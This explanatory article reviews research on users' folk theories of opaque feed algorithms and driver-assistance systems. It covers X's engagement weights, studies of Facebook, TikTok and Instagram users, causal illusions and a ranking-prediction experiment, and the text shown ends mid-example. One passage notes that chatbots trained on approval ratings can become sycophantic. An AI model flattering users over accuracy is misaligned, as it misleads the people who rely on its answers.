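# Folk theories of opaque AI systems: how users explain them, and what their reports reveal

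## What folk theories are and what feed algorithms optimize

Most people who use social media read it through a feed, a list of posts that a program called the feed algorithm selects and puts in order. The companies that run feeds disclose little about how the selection works, and users of chatbots know just as little about why a chatbot answers as it does. So users come up with their own explanations, which researchers who study how people use computers call folk theories.

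A typical case comes from Facebook. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) showed users two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over the past week or less and one with only the posts that had appeared in their feed. In the first column, one participant, P3, found posts from a friend whose posts she had never seen. She had long had her own explanation for not seeing them: "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person." Facebook's algorithm had most likely left the friend's posts out of her feed.

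A folk theory is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. P3's theory did not involve software, because she did not know that anything filtered her feed. Other theories are more technical but still tend to be inexact. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), a paper on algorithmic transparency, describes them as imprecise heuristics that people still base concrete plans on.

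A mental model is the representation a person uses to predict what a system will do with a given input, which makes it narrower than a folk theory. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a refrigerator. People can use the controls without understanding the thermodynamic cycle, but a useful model must let them answer what-if questions, such as what happens when they turn up the dial. Folk theories also cover questions such as what the builders want and whether the platform's goals conflict with the user's. The belief "If I like her posts, I will see more of them" is a mental model, and it becomes part of a folk theory once the user adds a reason. Researchers have mostly studied what folk theories reveal about users and, as Popowski and colleagues point out, have focused less on whether the theories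 are correct.

### How a feed algorithm ranks posts

X, formerly Twitter, gives the clearest view of the mechanism. It was the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code when Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) appeared, and it published much more in August 2026. When a user opens the app, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and some, according to X's own description of the code, from a worldwide pool. For each candidate, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number in a configuration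 file, and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20, while a report to the moderators had −234. The algorithm then adjusts the weighted sum in a few ways. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. Fifty posts pass this stage, and 35 reach the feed.

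The numbers are specific to X, but the design is common. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called an earlier version a standard engagement prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. Engagement here means measured user activity such as likes, replies, shares and watch time.

An example with invented weights shows what can go wrong. Suppose a system is deciding which of two posts to put at the top of a user's feed: one from a friend who writes that she is home from hospital, and one from a stranger who insults the user's home town. The system makes three predictions about each post.

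| Predicted action | Weight | Friend's news | Stranger's insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tap "not interested" | −40 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.72** | **1.12** |

The friend's post scores 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.08 = 0.72 and the insult scores 0.02 + 1.50 − 0.40 = 1.12, so the feed ranks the insult first. If asked that evening which post mattered more, the user would pick the friend's without hesitating.

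Every prediction in the table may be right, and this user really does answer insults about 15% of the time. The problem is the weights, which give ten points to a reply written in anger. With a reply weight below 6, the friend's post would win, even though the posts and the user would be the same. This is misaligned optimization, which means training or tuning a system towards a measurable target that departs from what its users or the public would endorse.

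Engagement sometimes matches what people want, since they also like and share things they are glad to have seen. The two are more likely to differ when engagement is measured by signals people give off without meaning to, such as pausing over a post. Narayanan thought it a good sign that Twitter in 2023 apparently did not predict such pauses, because ranking on them favours content that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 code does include predicted viewing time, though at only 0.004 points per second.

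The same problem can arise in chatbots. Their developers record approval signals, such as ratings, clicks or preference votes, and may train on them. If users rate flattering answers higher, training on those ratings can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

### Why users cannot see how it works

An opaque system is one whose inputs, rules or goals its users cannot inspect. Users of a feed cannot see its inputs. Facebook's algorithm drew on close to 100,000 factors at the time of the 2015 study, and a user who comes across the insult in the example does not see the 0.15 that put it there.

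Comparing feeds with a friend is of limited help because the algorithm's predictions are specific to each user. Two people who follow the same accounts can get different posts in a different order, and there is no standard feed to compare either one with. *Revealed* (2026), from the British think tank IPPR, warns that people are now less likely to see what anyone else is seeing.

Feed algorithms also change, so a user's theory that was sound in the summer could be wrong by winter without the user having made any mistake. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported that X changed the ordering of replies in July to favour people the reader follows. Mick, a user who follows each release of X's code, lists the weight on a predicted "not interested" in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026) as −43.2 in August and −55.72 in December,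 with three other values in between.

Omission may be the hardest obstacle to understanding a feed. A user can study the 35 posts on the screen but not the thousands ranked too low to appear, and the feed doesn't show that anything is missing. P3 could not have discovered the filter by studying her feed more closely. She would have had to visit her friend's page, and she had little reason to do that given her own theory.

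To reduce this opacity, X released a page called "Under the Hood" along with the August code, where users can download a file on how the ranking system has treated their account and posts. Pensler (2026), in *Auf GitHub*, reports that it works only for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. The file helps someone who wonders why nobody sees their posts, but not a reader like P3, whose question concerns somebody else's posts. Narayanan argued in 2023 that outsiders cannot work out from published code alone why one person saw one post, because they would also need the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter could not release without violating users' privacy. Even Mick, who reads every release with an AI model's help, could not confirm whether one new rule was live, because its last switch is missing from the public code.

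### How many users know that a filter exists

A 2015 study by Eslami and colleagues is the usual starting point for this research. The researchers asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to imagine that a friend had shared a public story, and whether it would appear in their feed. To the researchers' surprise, 25 of the 40 (62.5%) thought that it certainly would. These participants said that if they missed a friend's post, they must have scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely.

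Most of the 15 who knew about the filter had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and seven reasoned that Facebook had so much material that something had to be filtering it. The 15 opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others, and all of them had changed at least one feed setting. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, perhaps because Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reaches. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, which suggests that exposure to a feed is not enough to teach people that it is filtered.

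The researchers then let participants correct the algorithm's choices. Participants moved 43% of their friends between the categories "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly shown", but only 17% of a sample of individual posts between "shown" and "hidden", which suggests that the algorithm matched their preferences passably for posts but poorly for friends. More than half of the participants came to appreciate the filter during the session, since much of what it hid was chatter between other people. Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 who answered a follow-up message were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. But P3 had stopped using Facebook and wrote that she felt she had been lied to.

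The study's forty volunteers came from one area, so its results cannot provide a national figure. It also had no control group and relied on participants' own accounts of how their behaviour changed. It does show that an adult could use Facebook every day without knowing that a filter existed.

Recent surveys seem to show much wider awareness. The 2025 *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 85% of UK internet users said they knew that sites and apps use algorithms to tailor what people see, up from 81% a year earlier. Even among over-65s, the figure was 78%. But saying yes to a survey question is much easier than answering the question about Sarah. In Ofcom's own tests, four in ten search engine users felt confident about recognising advertising but failed to explain why sponsored links appeared at the top of a results page.

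Surveys that ask about understanding get lower numbers. *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress* (Meyer, 2018) reports a 2018 Pew Research Center finding that 53% of American adults on Facebook did not understand well why certain posts appeared in their feed. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK, in which 40% said they did not understand how social media algorithms work and 69% wanted more insight. Cybersmile campaigns for changes to feeds, so its figures deserve some caution, but a third survey had similar results. The consumer group Euroconsumers questioned 3,351 people in five EU countries in 2025, and 42% said they did not even notice algorithms shaping their feeds, according to the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms*. Most people have now heard of the filter, but many still cannot say how it works or tell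 when it is operating, which leaves plenty of room for folk theories.

### What it means for a theory to be right

A folk theory can easily be accurate in one of two ways but not the other. Its predictive accuracy is how often it correctly predicts the system's output, and its causal accuracy is how well it identifies the factors that produce that output. Eslami and colleagues mention Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they believed that these women posted too many baby pictures. The theory predicted well enough that a user who befriended a new mother would see baby pictures, but it was wrong about the cause. The pictures filled the feed because they were popular with other users and the feed ranked popular posts higher.

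Knowing an algorithm's real factors does not guarantee an accurate folk theory, even when the code is public. X published weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. People divided 234 by 0.5, and the claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights were correct, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies each one by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the reports or likes a post has already received.

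Researchers can measure predictive accuracy without access to the code by showing people posts and asking which one the algorithm would rank higher, as Popowski and colleagues did in an experiment with 1,250 participants. To measure causal accuracy, they need an account of how the system works to compare the theory with. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) states that the researchers could not check whether users' mental models were accurate because there was no public model of YouTube's system.

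A user report is a statement to the company, a third party or the public that a system did something wrong or unexpected. It can contain a symptom ("my feed changed", "nobody sees my posts any more"), a cause ("they are suppressing me"), or both. P3 described the symptom correctly but was wrong about the cause. People who post can make the same mistake. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* recalls that many conservative users of the old Twitter felt that the company was restricting their reach. One possible cause of a fall in reach is a shadowban, which reduces the reach of a user's posts without notifying them. But a new weight that applies to everyone, or an audience that had lost interest, would look the same from inside one account. Anyone who dismisses a report because the cause sounds paranoid also dismisses the observation, which may be correct.

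How much this matters depends on what the report is for. Trust here means willingness to rely on a system, and oversight means the ability of users, companies, researchers and regulators to notice and correct its faults. People can trust a system just because they can predict what it will do, and Popowski and colleagues note that people trust algorithms more when they can. An accurate description of a symptom may be enough to notice a fault, but somebody has to find the cause to correct it.

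That usually means an audit, a systematic test of a system's behaviour that does not rely on the operator's description of it. Auditors often run sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users under controlled conditions. An audit may show that a report, or a sudden rise in reports, was a false alarm, with no corresponding fault in the system. It may also find a miss, a fault that users did not report. Misses can happen easily. In the 2015 study, P3 wanted to see her friend's posts and was not getting them, but as far as she knew there was nothing to report to Facebook.

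## How users form and revise a theory

Users usually start to form a theory about an algorithm when something unexpected happens. They look for a cause, drawing on what they have seen and what they have heard from friends or the news. Some test their explanation. Users then keep it, change it or lose interest. Researchers worked out this sequence mainly from interviews with Facebook users in 2016, young users of three platforms in 2018 and TikTok users in 2021. More recently, they have studied Instagram and TikTok again, as well as cars that partly drive themselves.

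### The surprise

Users often start forming a theory after a trivial event. For one Facebook user in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018), it was a boyfriend's remark that he had not seen a particular post. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (Vera and Ghosh, 2025), a TikTok user reported that videos tagged #antibiotics kept appearing after a friend borrowed the user's phone and looked up a health problem. A driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) was driving 75 miles per hour on the freeway when her car braked for no reason she could see.

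Users who notice a change to a platform don't always recognise whether the algorithm or a visible feature has changed. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks with written prompts, drawing exercises and interviews. All of them noticed changes to the platforms they used. All but three described at least one change to an algorithm, but in about two thirds of those cases they did not connect the change with an algorithm. When DeVito asked specifically for algorithmic changes, slightly under half of the examples were changes to visible features, such as a new layout or option.

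One participant, who was getting fewer reactions than five years earlier, wondered, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" Both explanations fit what they saw. DeVito counted a change whenever a participant perceived one, whether or not the platform had altered anything, so we cannot tell from her study how many of these observations were false alarms.

### The search for a cause

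The best-known collection of theories comes from *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016). The researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them what the feed algorithm had selected and left out. Together, the participants came up with ten theories, which Quartz listed in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*.

The Personal Engagement Theory was that the more a user interacts with someone, the more of that person's posts they see. People who held the Global Popularity Theory thought that a post spreads further as more people like it and comment on it. The Format Theory was that plain text posts reached more people than posts with a photo or video. Others thought that the feed favoured new friends (Fresh Blood), people from the same group as the user (Narcissus) or original photos over shared ones. Under the Control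 Panel Theory, users' own settings and the posts they had hidden shaped what they saw. In the Theory of Loud and Quiet Friends, posts from people who posted constantly crowded out everyone else's.

Two of the theories are hard to reconcile. In the Randomness Theory, Facebook picked a share of a friend's posts at random; one participant guessed 20%. In the Eye of Providence Theory, Facebook was powerful, perceptive and ultimately unknowable. One man saw very liberal posts from his friends and concluded that Facebook had worked out his politics.

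In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users about the For You page, the app's main feed of recommended videos. Participants believed that the algorithm actively suppressed content related to marginalized identities, including those based on race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity. The researchers called this the Identity Strainer Theory because users pictured an algorithm that strains certain people out. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025) adds the experiences of Black femme creators to this theory. Interviews can show that people hold this belief and what they do about it, but finding out whether it is true requires testing the platform.

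Vera and Ghosh asked 14 current and former TikTok users about unwanted videos they kept getting. Many blamed something they had done themselves, such as a single search. One said that the algorithm had "over-emphasized that one search" and kept showing them the topic for the next five weeks. Some suspected that they had put the phone down while a video played in a loop, and that TikTok had treated this as interest. Others blamed their friends' viewing, or thought that TikTok was pushing whatever was popular. One explanation for misogynistic videos was that people who objected to them kept reposting them to criticise them. The researchers had recruited people who could describe content they were trying to avoid, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

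Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 Instagram users and found broader judgements about what the algorithm does to people. Five matched an earlier framework, in which users see algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. In the three new ones, participants thought that they could manage their algorithm, that a feed reveals something about its owner's interests and identity, and that algorithms shape people's opinions and behaviour. These judgements affect whether users think the feed serves their interests, but don't help them predict the next post.

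Drivers of cars with advanced driver assistance see the system's decisions as they happen, and they usually know what the right decision would have been. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 Americans, 12 of them Tesla drivers, who had each owned such a car for at least six months. Most of the drivers' theories were about what the car could "see". One driver thought that a busy street overwhelmed it. Another, who had crossed the empty parts of Montana and North Dakota, thought that it stopped working properly when there was too little for it to see. A third said that the car would not avoid anything that didn't look like a cone, while a fourth had watched his car swerve around a deer. Each theory came from one person's own driving, and the third driver might have abandoned the cone theory after hearing about the deer.

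Some explanations recur across very different systems. Users of Facebook, TikTok and Instagram all described an algorithm that responds to what they do, and Perry and Ammari cite earlier research in which Spotify listeners described a machine they could train. These users are broadly right, since feeds use people's past behaviour to predict what they will do next. Social media users also repeatedly mention popularity and the company's profits, though neither has an obvious counterpart when a car brakes automatically.

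People also tend to think of the system as having a mind. Some Spotify listeners described a social being that watches them, and drivers talked about cars that hesitate. The ethnography *Precarity, discrimination and (in)visibility* describes YouTube creators who saw the algorithm as an omnipotent god. A feed and a car have little in common technically, so this habit probably comes from how people explain things in general.

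### Where the explanations come from

DeVito and colleagues looked most closely at the sources of folk theories. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 around a Midwestern university about whichever of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter they posted to most. When a participant mentioned a factor, the interviewers wrote it on a card. They then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience for their posts. They also asked how the participant knew about each factor.

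To form their theories, 89% of participants drew on their own experience of the platform, and half combined this with outside sources, mostly friends, partners and the media. One Instagram user saw only weightlifting videos on the Explore page, while their brother saw cats and wrestling. The user attributed the wrestling to an old post featuring the wrestler John Cena that the brother had liked.

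Users could also test a theory by noticing that something it predicted did not happen. An exchange student from Singapore decided that Instagram ignored location, because posts from people in the United States did not rank above posts from friends back home. The check was sensible, but the student may have interacted more with old friends than with new ones, which could have hidden a real effect of location.

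Other participants reasoned from the app's design or the company's motives. One saw a button for hiding similar content and concluded that Facebook must take a post's content into account. Another thought that Instagram put celebrities and verified accounts at the top because they brought in money.

Everyone who relied only on the platform scored above the group's average on a measure of internet skills, and everyone who favoured outside sources scored below it. One of the less skilled users tagged friends in Facebook posts without realising that friends of friends would see the posts too. A friend called to complain and explained the privacy settings, which the user's mother had already recommended. These subgroups are small, as there were only 28 participants, but it makes sense that people who find an interface hard to read would ask somebody else.

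### Trying it out

Most informal tests are brief. In DeVito's 2021 study, one participant might stop posting for a while after a change, and two others gave themselves about an hour to explore. On TikTok, nine of Vera and Ghosh's 14 participants tried to get rid of unwanted videos by scrolling past them quickly, because they believed the algorithm measures viewing time. Only two used the "Not interested" feature.

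One of DeVito's participants suspected that Facebook's reactions, such as "like", "love" and anger, had different effects on what people saw, and recruited nine friends to test this. The group chose five other friends, five pages and five groups. Three people gave only likes to posts from these sources, three gave only loves, three reacted as they normally would, and one did not react at all. They recorded how often the sources appeared in their feeds and found that sources appeared more often when they received loves.

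The group compared different conditions, which hardly anyone else in these studies did. But each reaction condition had only three people, so one unusual feed could have produced the result, and only one person used no reactions. The participants also knew what they were testing. Their finding may well be right, but ten people are too few to confirm it.

Users may not form much of a theory even after a week of deliberately trying to steer their recommendations. Cao, Wen and Liu (2025), in *Algorithmic Gossiping*, asked 16 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to spend four days bringing a new topic into their recommendations and three days getting rid of it. Only six could give a structured description of how the algorithm worked when asked on the fourth and seventh days. The study is still in progress, but it suggests that people can learn tricks for handling a feed without forming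 a general theory of how it works.

### Keeping the theory or changing it

DeVito and colleagues tested how firmly people held their theories by giving them a second set of cards with factors they had not mentioned. The researchers judged 60.7% of the theories malleable and 28.6% rigid, and could not classify the rest. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20% of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their model. Another presented a theory as fact but called it a guess when challenged. By contrast, one person rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted their own observations.

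People with rigid theories tended to rely on what they had seen on the platform, with little input from anyone else. The proportion of malleable theories may be too high, though, because the interviewers introduced the new factors as ones that people often mention, and it is easy to add a card that a researcher has just handed you. The card exercise did not test the harder step of giving up a theory after it has failed for months.

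Theories also survive because they are useful. One student, who had recently moved from India, wanted friends at home to see photos of life in America, but the posts got little attention. While searching Instagram for a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags. After adding hashtags to posts, the student got more attention from friends at home and came to believe that hashtags mainly determined who saw a post. DeVito and colleagues call a theory like this "good enough", whether or not it is technically correct.

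People also form theories about much simpler machines. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton, who found that some people treat a thermostat like a tap, as if turning it further made more heat flow. A thermostat is actually a switch that goes on and off to hold a temperature. Even so, people with the tap theory sometimes used less energy than people who understood the device better.

Usefulness also affects which theories people act on. When the 2016 researchers asked their Facebook participants how they would change their feeds, they used only two of the ten theories, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Both give the user something to do, which the theory that the feed is random does not. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

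How much people revise also depends on how detailed their theory is. DeVito distinguished four levels in 2021. At the simplest level, people knew some computation was going on, which one of them called "internet magic". At the second, they believed it had a particular effect, such as choosing posts. At the third, they had a list of factors, and at the fourth, they had rules for how the factors worked together. People at the two simpler levels made small adjustments after a change and sometimes gave up. Those with lists or rules looked for more information, experimented more and largely succeeded in adapting.

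Users never find a satisfactory explanation for some events. Several drivers in Perry and Ammari's study described phantom braking, in which the car suddenly slows for no apparent reason. One suspected shadows from overpasses. Another wondered whether the camera mistook something for a hole, but said he hadn't figured out "the latest bout". Drivers cannot safely recreate the same road, traffic and light to test these explanations.

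### Why honest observation misleads

The student with the hashtags had real evidence, because attention rose after the change. What the student did not have was a record of how similar posts would have done without hashtags over the same period. Psychologists study this kind of problem as contingency learning, which means learning from experience whether one event makes another more or less likely. *Causal illusions in the classroom* gives the standard measure:

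ΔP = P(effect given cause) − P(effect given no cause)

ΔP is positive when the effect is more common with the supposed cause than without it, negative when it is less common, and zero when it is equally common.

Suppose a creator believes that a platform suppresses posts with a certain hashtag. Sixteen of her 20 posts with the hashtag did badly, and so did four of her five posts without it.

| | Did badly | Did well | Share that did badly |
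|---|---|---|---|
| With the hashtag | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Without the hashtag | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Her posts do badly 80% of the time with or without the hashtag, so ΔP is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, and her record is no reason to blame the hashtag. But she has seen the hashtag coincide with a bad result 16 times, and that feels like proof. The four bad posts without the hashtag are easy to forget because she had no theory about them.

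Her record would also be weak evidence if the numbers had come out differently. Suppose the true failure rate is 80% with or without the hashtag. In a sample of five posts without it, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer would fail. If 80% of her posts with the hashtag failed, ΔP would then be at least 0.2, and the hashtag would look harmful by chance.

Even a large and reliable ΔP would not prove that the hashtag was the cause. If she used it only on posts about local politics, her followers might just be bored by local politics. To separate the effect of the hashtag from that of the topic, she would have to decide at random which posts got the hashtag.

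Many experiments show that people, like the creator, think their actions control outcomes that they don't affect. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* (2024) describes a classic experiment in which participants chose on each of 40 trials whether to press a button, saw whether a light came on, and then judged how far the button controlled the light. In some conditions, the light was equally likely to come on whether or not they pressed the button. Participants still judged that the button had more control when the light came on often than when it came on rarely.

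*Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* reports that a frequent cause makes the illusion worse, especially when the effect is also frequent. Both are frequent in the creator's case, since 80% of her posts have the hashtag and 80% do badly. Reach is a number rather than a simple success or failure, but *Learning and causal illusion* reports the same bias for outcomes that vary by degree.

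More experience may not help either. In *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, one group saw 48 cases and another saw 288. The supposed cause had no correlation with the outcome, but both were frequent, and the illusion that one caused the other persisted even after the longer training. A year of daily posting might therefore not make a creator's theory more accurate.

*Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) notes that people are generally good at detecting real causal relationships and sensitive to how strong they are. Their consistent error is to see a relationship where none exists. Some of this error may come from how researchers measure it. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2023) criticises one-directional scales because they give people no way to answer that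 the supposed cause prevents the effect. The illusion has appeared in many tasks, but its size is less certain.

*When is a causal illusion an illusion?* (2024) reviews experiments in which frequent outcomes made people more willing to report a cause but no worse at telling whether there was one. People also reported more causes when they earned more for correctly spotting one. A creator whose rent depends on her reach is in a similar position, because she could lose far more by overlooking real suppression than by dropping a harmless hashtag. Her suspicion may therefore be a reasonable precaution even when it is poor evidence that she is being suppressed.

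Users of real systems also often lack one half of the comparison. One of Perry and Ammari's drivers had a car that jerked at the gravel road leading to his home. Whenever it happened, he pressed a button that sent a recording to the manufacturer's engineers, and eventually an update fixed the problem. He thought his recordings had helped, but he couldn't be sure. If he reported the fault on every drive, he had no way of knowing whether the update would have come anyway. TikTok users who always scroll quickly past unwanted videos have the same gap in their evidence.

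Telling people about good experimental design does not necessarily prevent causal illusions. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (2025) found that explaining how patients were assigned to the treated and untreated groups did not reduce them. The review *Illusions of causality* (2015) compares judging causes by intuition to judging size by eye, which people often do well enough. When the answer matters, they use a tape measure, and the equivalent for causes is an experiment.

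### How a theory spreads

Creators who earn a living from a platform have strong reasons to share what they observe about it. Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, studied British beauty vloggers over three years and interviewed ten of them, plus nine people who worked in the industry around them. She uses the term "algorithmic gossip" respectfully to describe their shared theories and strategies. YouTube told creators little about how it promoted videos, so talking to each other was one of the few ways they could notice a change.

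Some of this gossip cost money. The Internet Creators Guild, a non-profit organisation, gave members a log of platform changes that was based on creators' experiences and had not been confirmed by YouTube. Membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and many of the vloggers could not afford it. One of them got her information mostly from "disgruntled friends and acquaintances". This sample is skewed, because people whose videos are doing well have less reason to complain. Someone who relies on it will often hear about bad results, which makes a causal illusion more likely.

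Creators can also buy theories. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers by selling creators their accounts of how YouTube decides what to show. *Learning the algorithm* (Urban, 2026) analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm and found that they repeatedly presented visibility as something creators can improve through metrics, adjustments and self-discipline. Creators sometimes push back. *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes* examined 144 posts from a Reddit forum for new YouTubers and found attempts to demystify the algorithm alongside gossip and myths.

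People often pass on advice without the evidence for it. In the Douyin diaries, participants shared 24 of the 38 strategies they had thought of or heard about, but only 19 of 47 anecdotes. A person who hears "don't use that hashtag" can't tell whether the advice is based on 500 posts or just a few.

Agreement from others makes people more confident in a theory. One Douyin user had long suspected that friends' likes affected her recommendations, and she became much surer after discussing it with a friend who agreed. Disagreement can stop people from testing an idea. Another participant ignored a vlogger's tip about Douyin's settings because a friend had once told him it wouldn't work.

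The Facebook user whose boyfriend had missed a post shows how little evidence such a confirmation can add. The user had noticed in high school that likes and comments seemed to matter, had watched the results of their own activity, and had talked to friends. The boyfriend seemed to confirm the theory when he said that Facebook filtered posts by likes, an idea he had got from a Reddit post. The theory was broadly reasonable, but his agreement added only whatever the post's unknown author had known.

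Complaints are stronger evidence when creators notice a problem independently. Suppose a creator is 1.5 times as likely to complain about a hashtag if the platform suppresses it as if it doesn't. One complaint then multiplies the odds of suppression by 1.5. Complaints from ten creators who each noticed the problem independently would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth said in a video, all ten complaints together multiply the odds by only 1.5.

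Creators can independently arrive at the same wrong explanation for a drop in reach. If audiences shrink every August, thousands of creators will see their reach fall in the same week, and many may blame whatever they last changed. Although their reports would be good evidence that reach had fallen, they wouldn't reliably explain why.

A rumour from December 2017 seemed to confirm itself. The fact-checking site Snopes began to hear about a message that Facebook users were copying and posting. The message claimed that a new algorithm showed them posts from only about two dozen friends, and asked anyone who saw it to leave a quick comment. Only friends who had seen the message could answer, and many of those would not have bothered. A user with 400 friends might get 20 replies, all from familiar names, and conclude that the rumour was true.

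## How well users can predict an algorithm in experiments

The Facebook users who believed that rumour could not check it, because they did not know the rules that had picked their posts. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the rules. Popowski and colleagues built 25 ranking algorithms, showed each of 1,250 participants a feed sorted by one of the algorithms, and measured how well participants could predict its ranking of unseen posts.

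The posts were all about politics and came from the home feeds of many Twitter/X users. Each showed its text, date and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views. Participants studied a feed of 12 posts for at least a minute. Six came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth. A banner explained that users of a real feed would be unlikely ever to see the lower ones. Participants could add more posts, eight at a time, but nobody told them anything about the algorithm.

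They then saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. They were scored on thirty more pairs, without feedback. Every pair contained one post from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth. Each correct answer beyond the fifteenth earned ten cents. Finally, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated each description from 0 (no real match with the algorithm) to 3 (a complete match).

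### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. They reason that a person has to recognise the idea behind a ranking, hold all of it in mind, and then apply it the way the algorithm does.

An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Sorting by likes is easily available, since every post displays its likes and people expect them to matter. Sorting by the number of first-person pronouns isn't available, because hardly anyone counts uses of "I" and "we" when reading a political post.

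An algorithm is compact if people can treat what it does as one idea. One of the 25 algorithms put the most toxic posts first, using a machine-learning model that real platforms use for moderation. The model is complicated, but people only need the idea of a vicious post to understand the ranking. Another algorithm ranked posts by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views. All three numbers are on the screen, but people have no existing concept that matches the formula.

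An algorithm is aligned if it and the person apply the idea in the same way. A feed that shows the newest posts first is aligned because both go by the same dates. In one version of the likes algorithm, the researchers broke this condition by randomly swapping some posts' positions, so even someone who had worked out the rule would sometimes disagree with the ranking. "Aligned" does not mean aligned with human values here, as it usually does in writing about AI. The feed that put the most toxic posts at the top counted as aligned because the model's ranking largely matched readers' judgments of which posts were most toxic.

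Five of the 25 algorithms met all three conditions, and participants predicted their rankings correctly 85% of the time. For the other 20, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants were right 79.6% of the time on the least predictable of the five, and 61.6% of the time on the most predictable of the 20.

An algorithm's technical complexity did not determine how hard it was to predict. One of the five algorithms used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate how well each post was written. Two others counted pronouns or commas, which takes a few lines of code, yet participants did little better than chance at predicting either.

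The claim that all three conditions are necessary is less secure. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three had a significant effect, but the estimates are imprecise enough that one condition alone could still help a little. The random swaps also lowered scores, both by making correct theories give wrong answers and by misleading people during practice. One participant, whose feed put factual posts first with some random errors, initially thought that it ranked news above opinion, "but then I had no idea". This theory was right, but the participant gave it up partly because of the feedback.

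### Right answers from wrong theories

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the algorithm strongly or completely. They included 125 people who had studied one of the five predictable algorithms, about half of those groups, and eight of the roughly 1,000 other participants.

Participants whose description of the rule was completely correct got 97.5% of the test pairs right, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. People who found the rule applied it easily, but most never found it.

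People who didn't find the rule usually guessed the most familiar factors. When the algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement, 44% of participants still thought engagement mattered. Another 19% wrongly named the posting time, and 17% a post's political leaning. About half of the incorrect theories included only one factor.

More than 50 participants said they had added factors after getting practice questions wrong. One ended up with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden, but didn't explain how these combined. A theory like that is hard to refute and hard to use, because some mixture of the factors will fit almost any result.

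Some wrong theories still worked very well. About 100 of the 1,250 participants (about 8%) scored 80% or more with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. Luck cannot explain this, because only about one would have scored that high if everyone had guessed. One woman put the post with fewer words on top and got 87% right, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two people in the pronoun group scored almost perfectly after deciding that posts 15, 16 or 17 days old ranked lower.

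These participants had found features that were correlated with the real ones in this collection of posts. The clearest case is the algorithm that sorted by likes alone. Many people who saw it thought that retweets, replies or views also counted. The researchers found that ranking by any one of these three would order every test pair the same way as ranking by likes. These participants could not have learned from the practice questions that they were wrong.

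In an invented example where likes and retweets are no longer correlated, an algorithm ranks posts by likes, but a user believes it ranks them by retweets.

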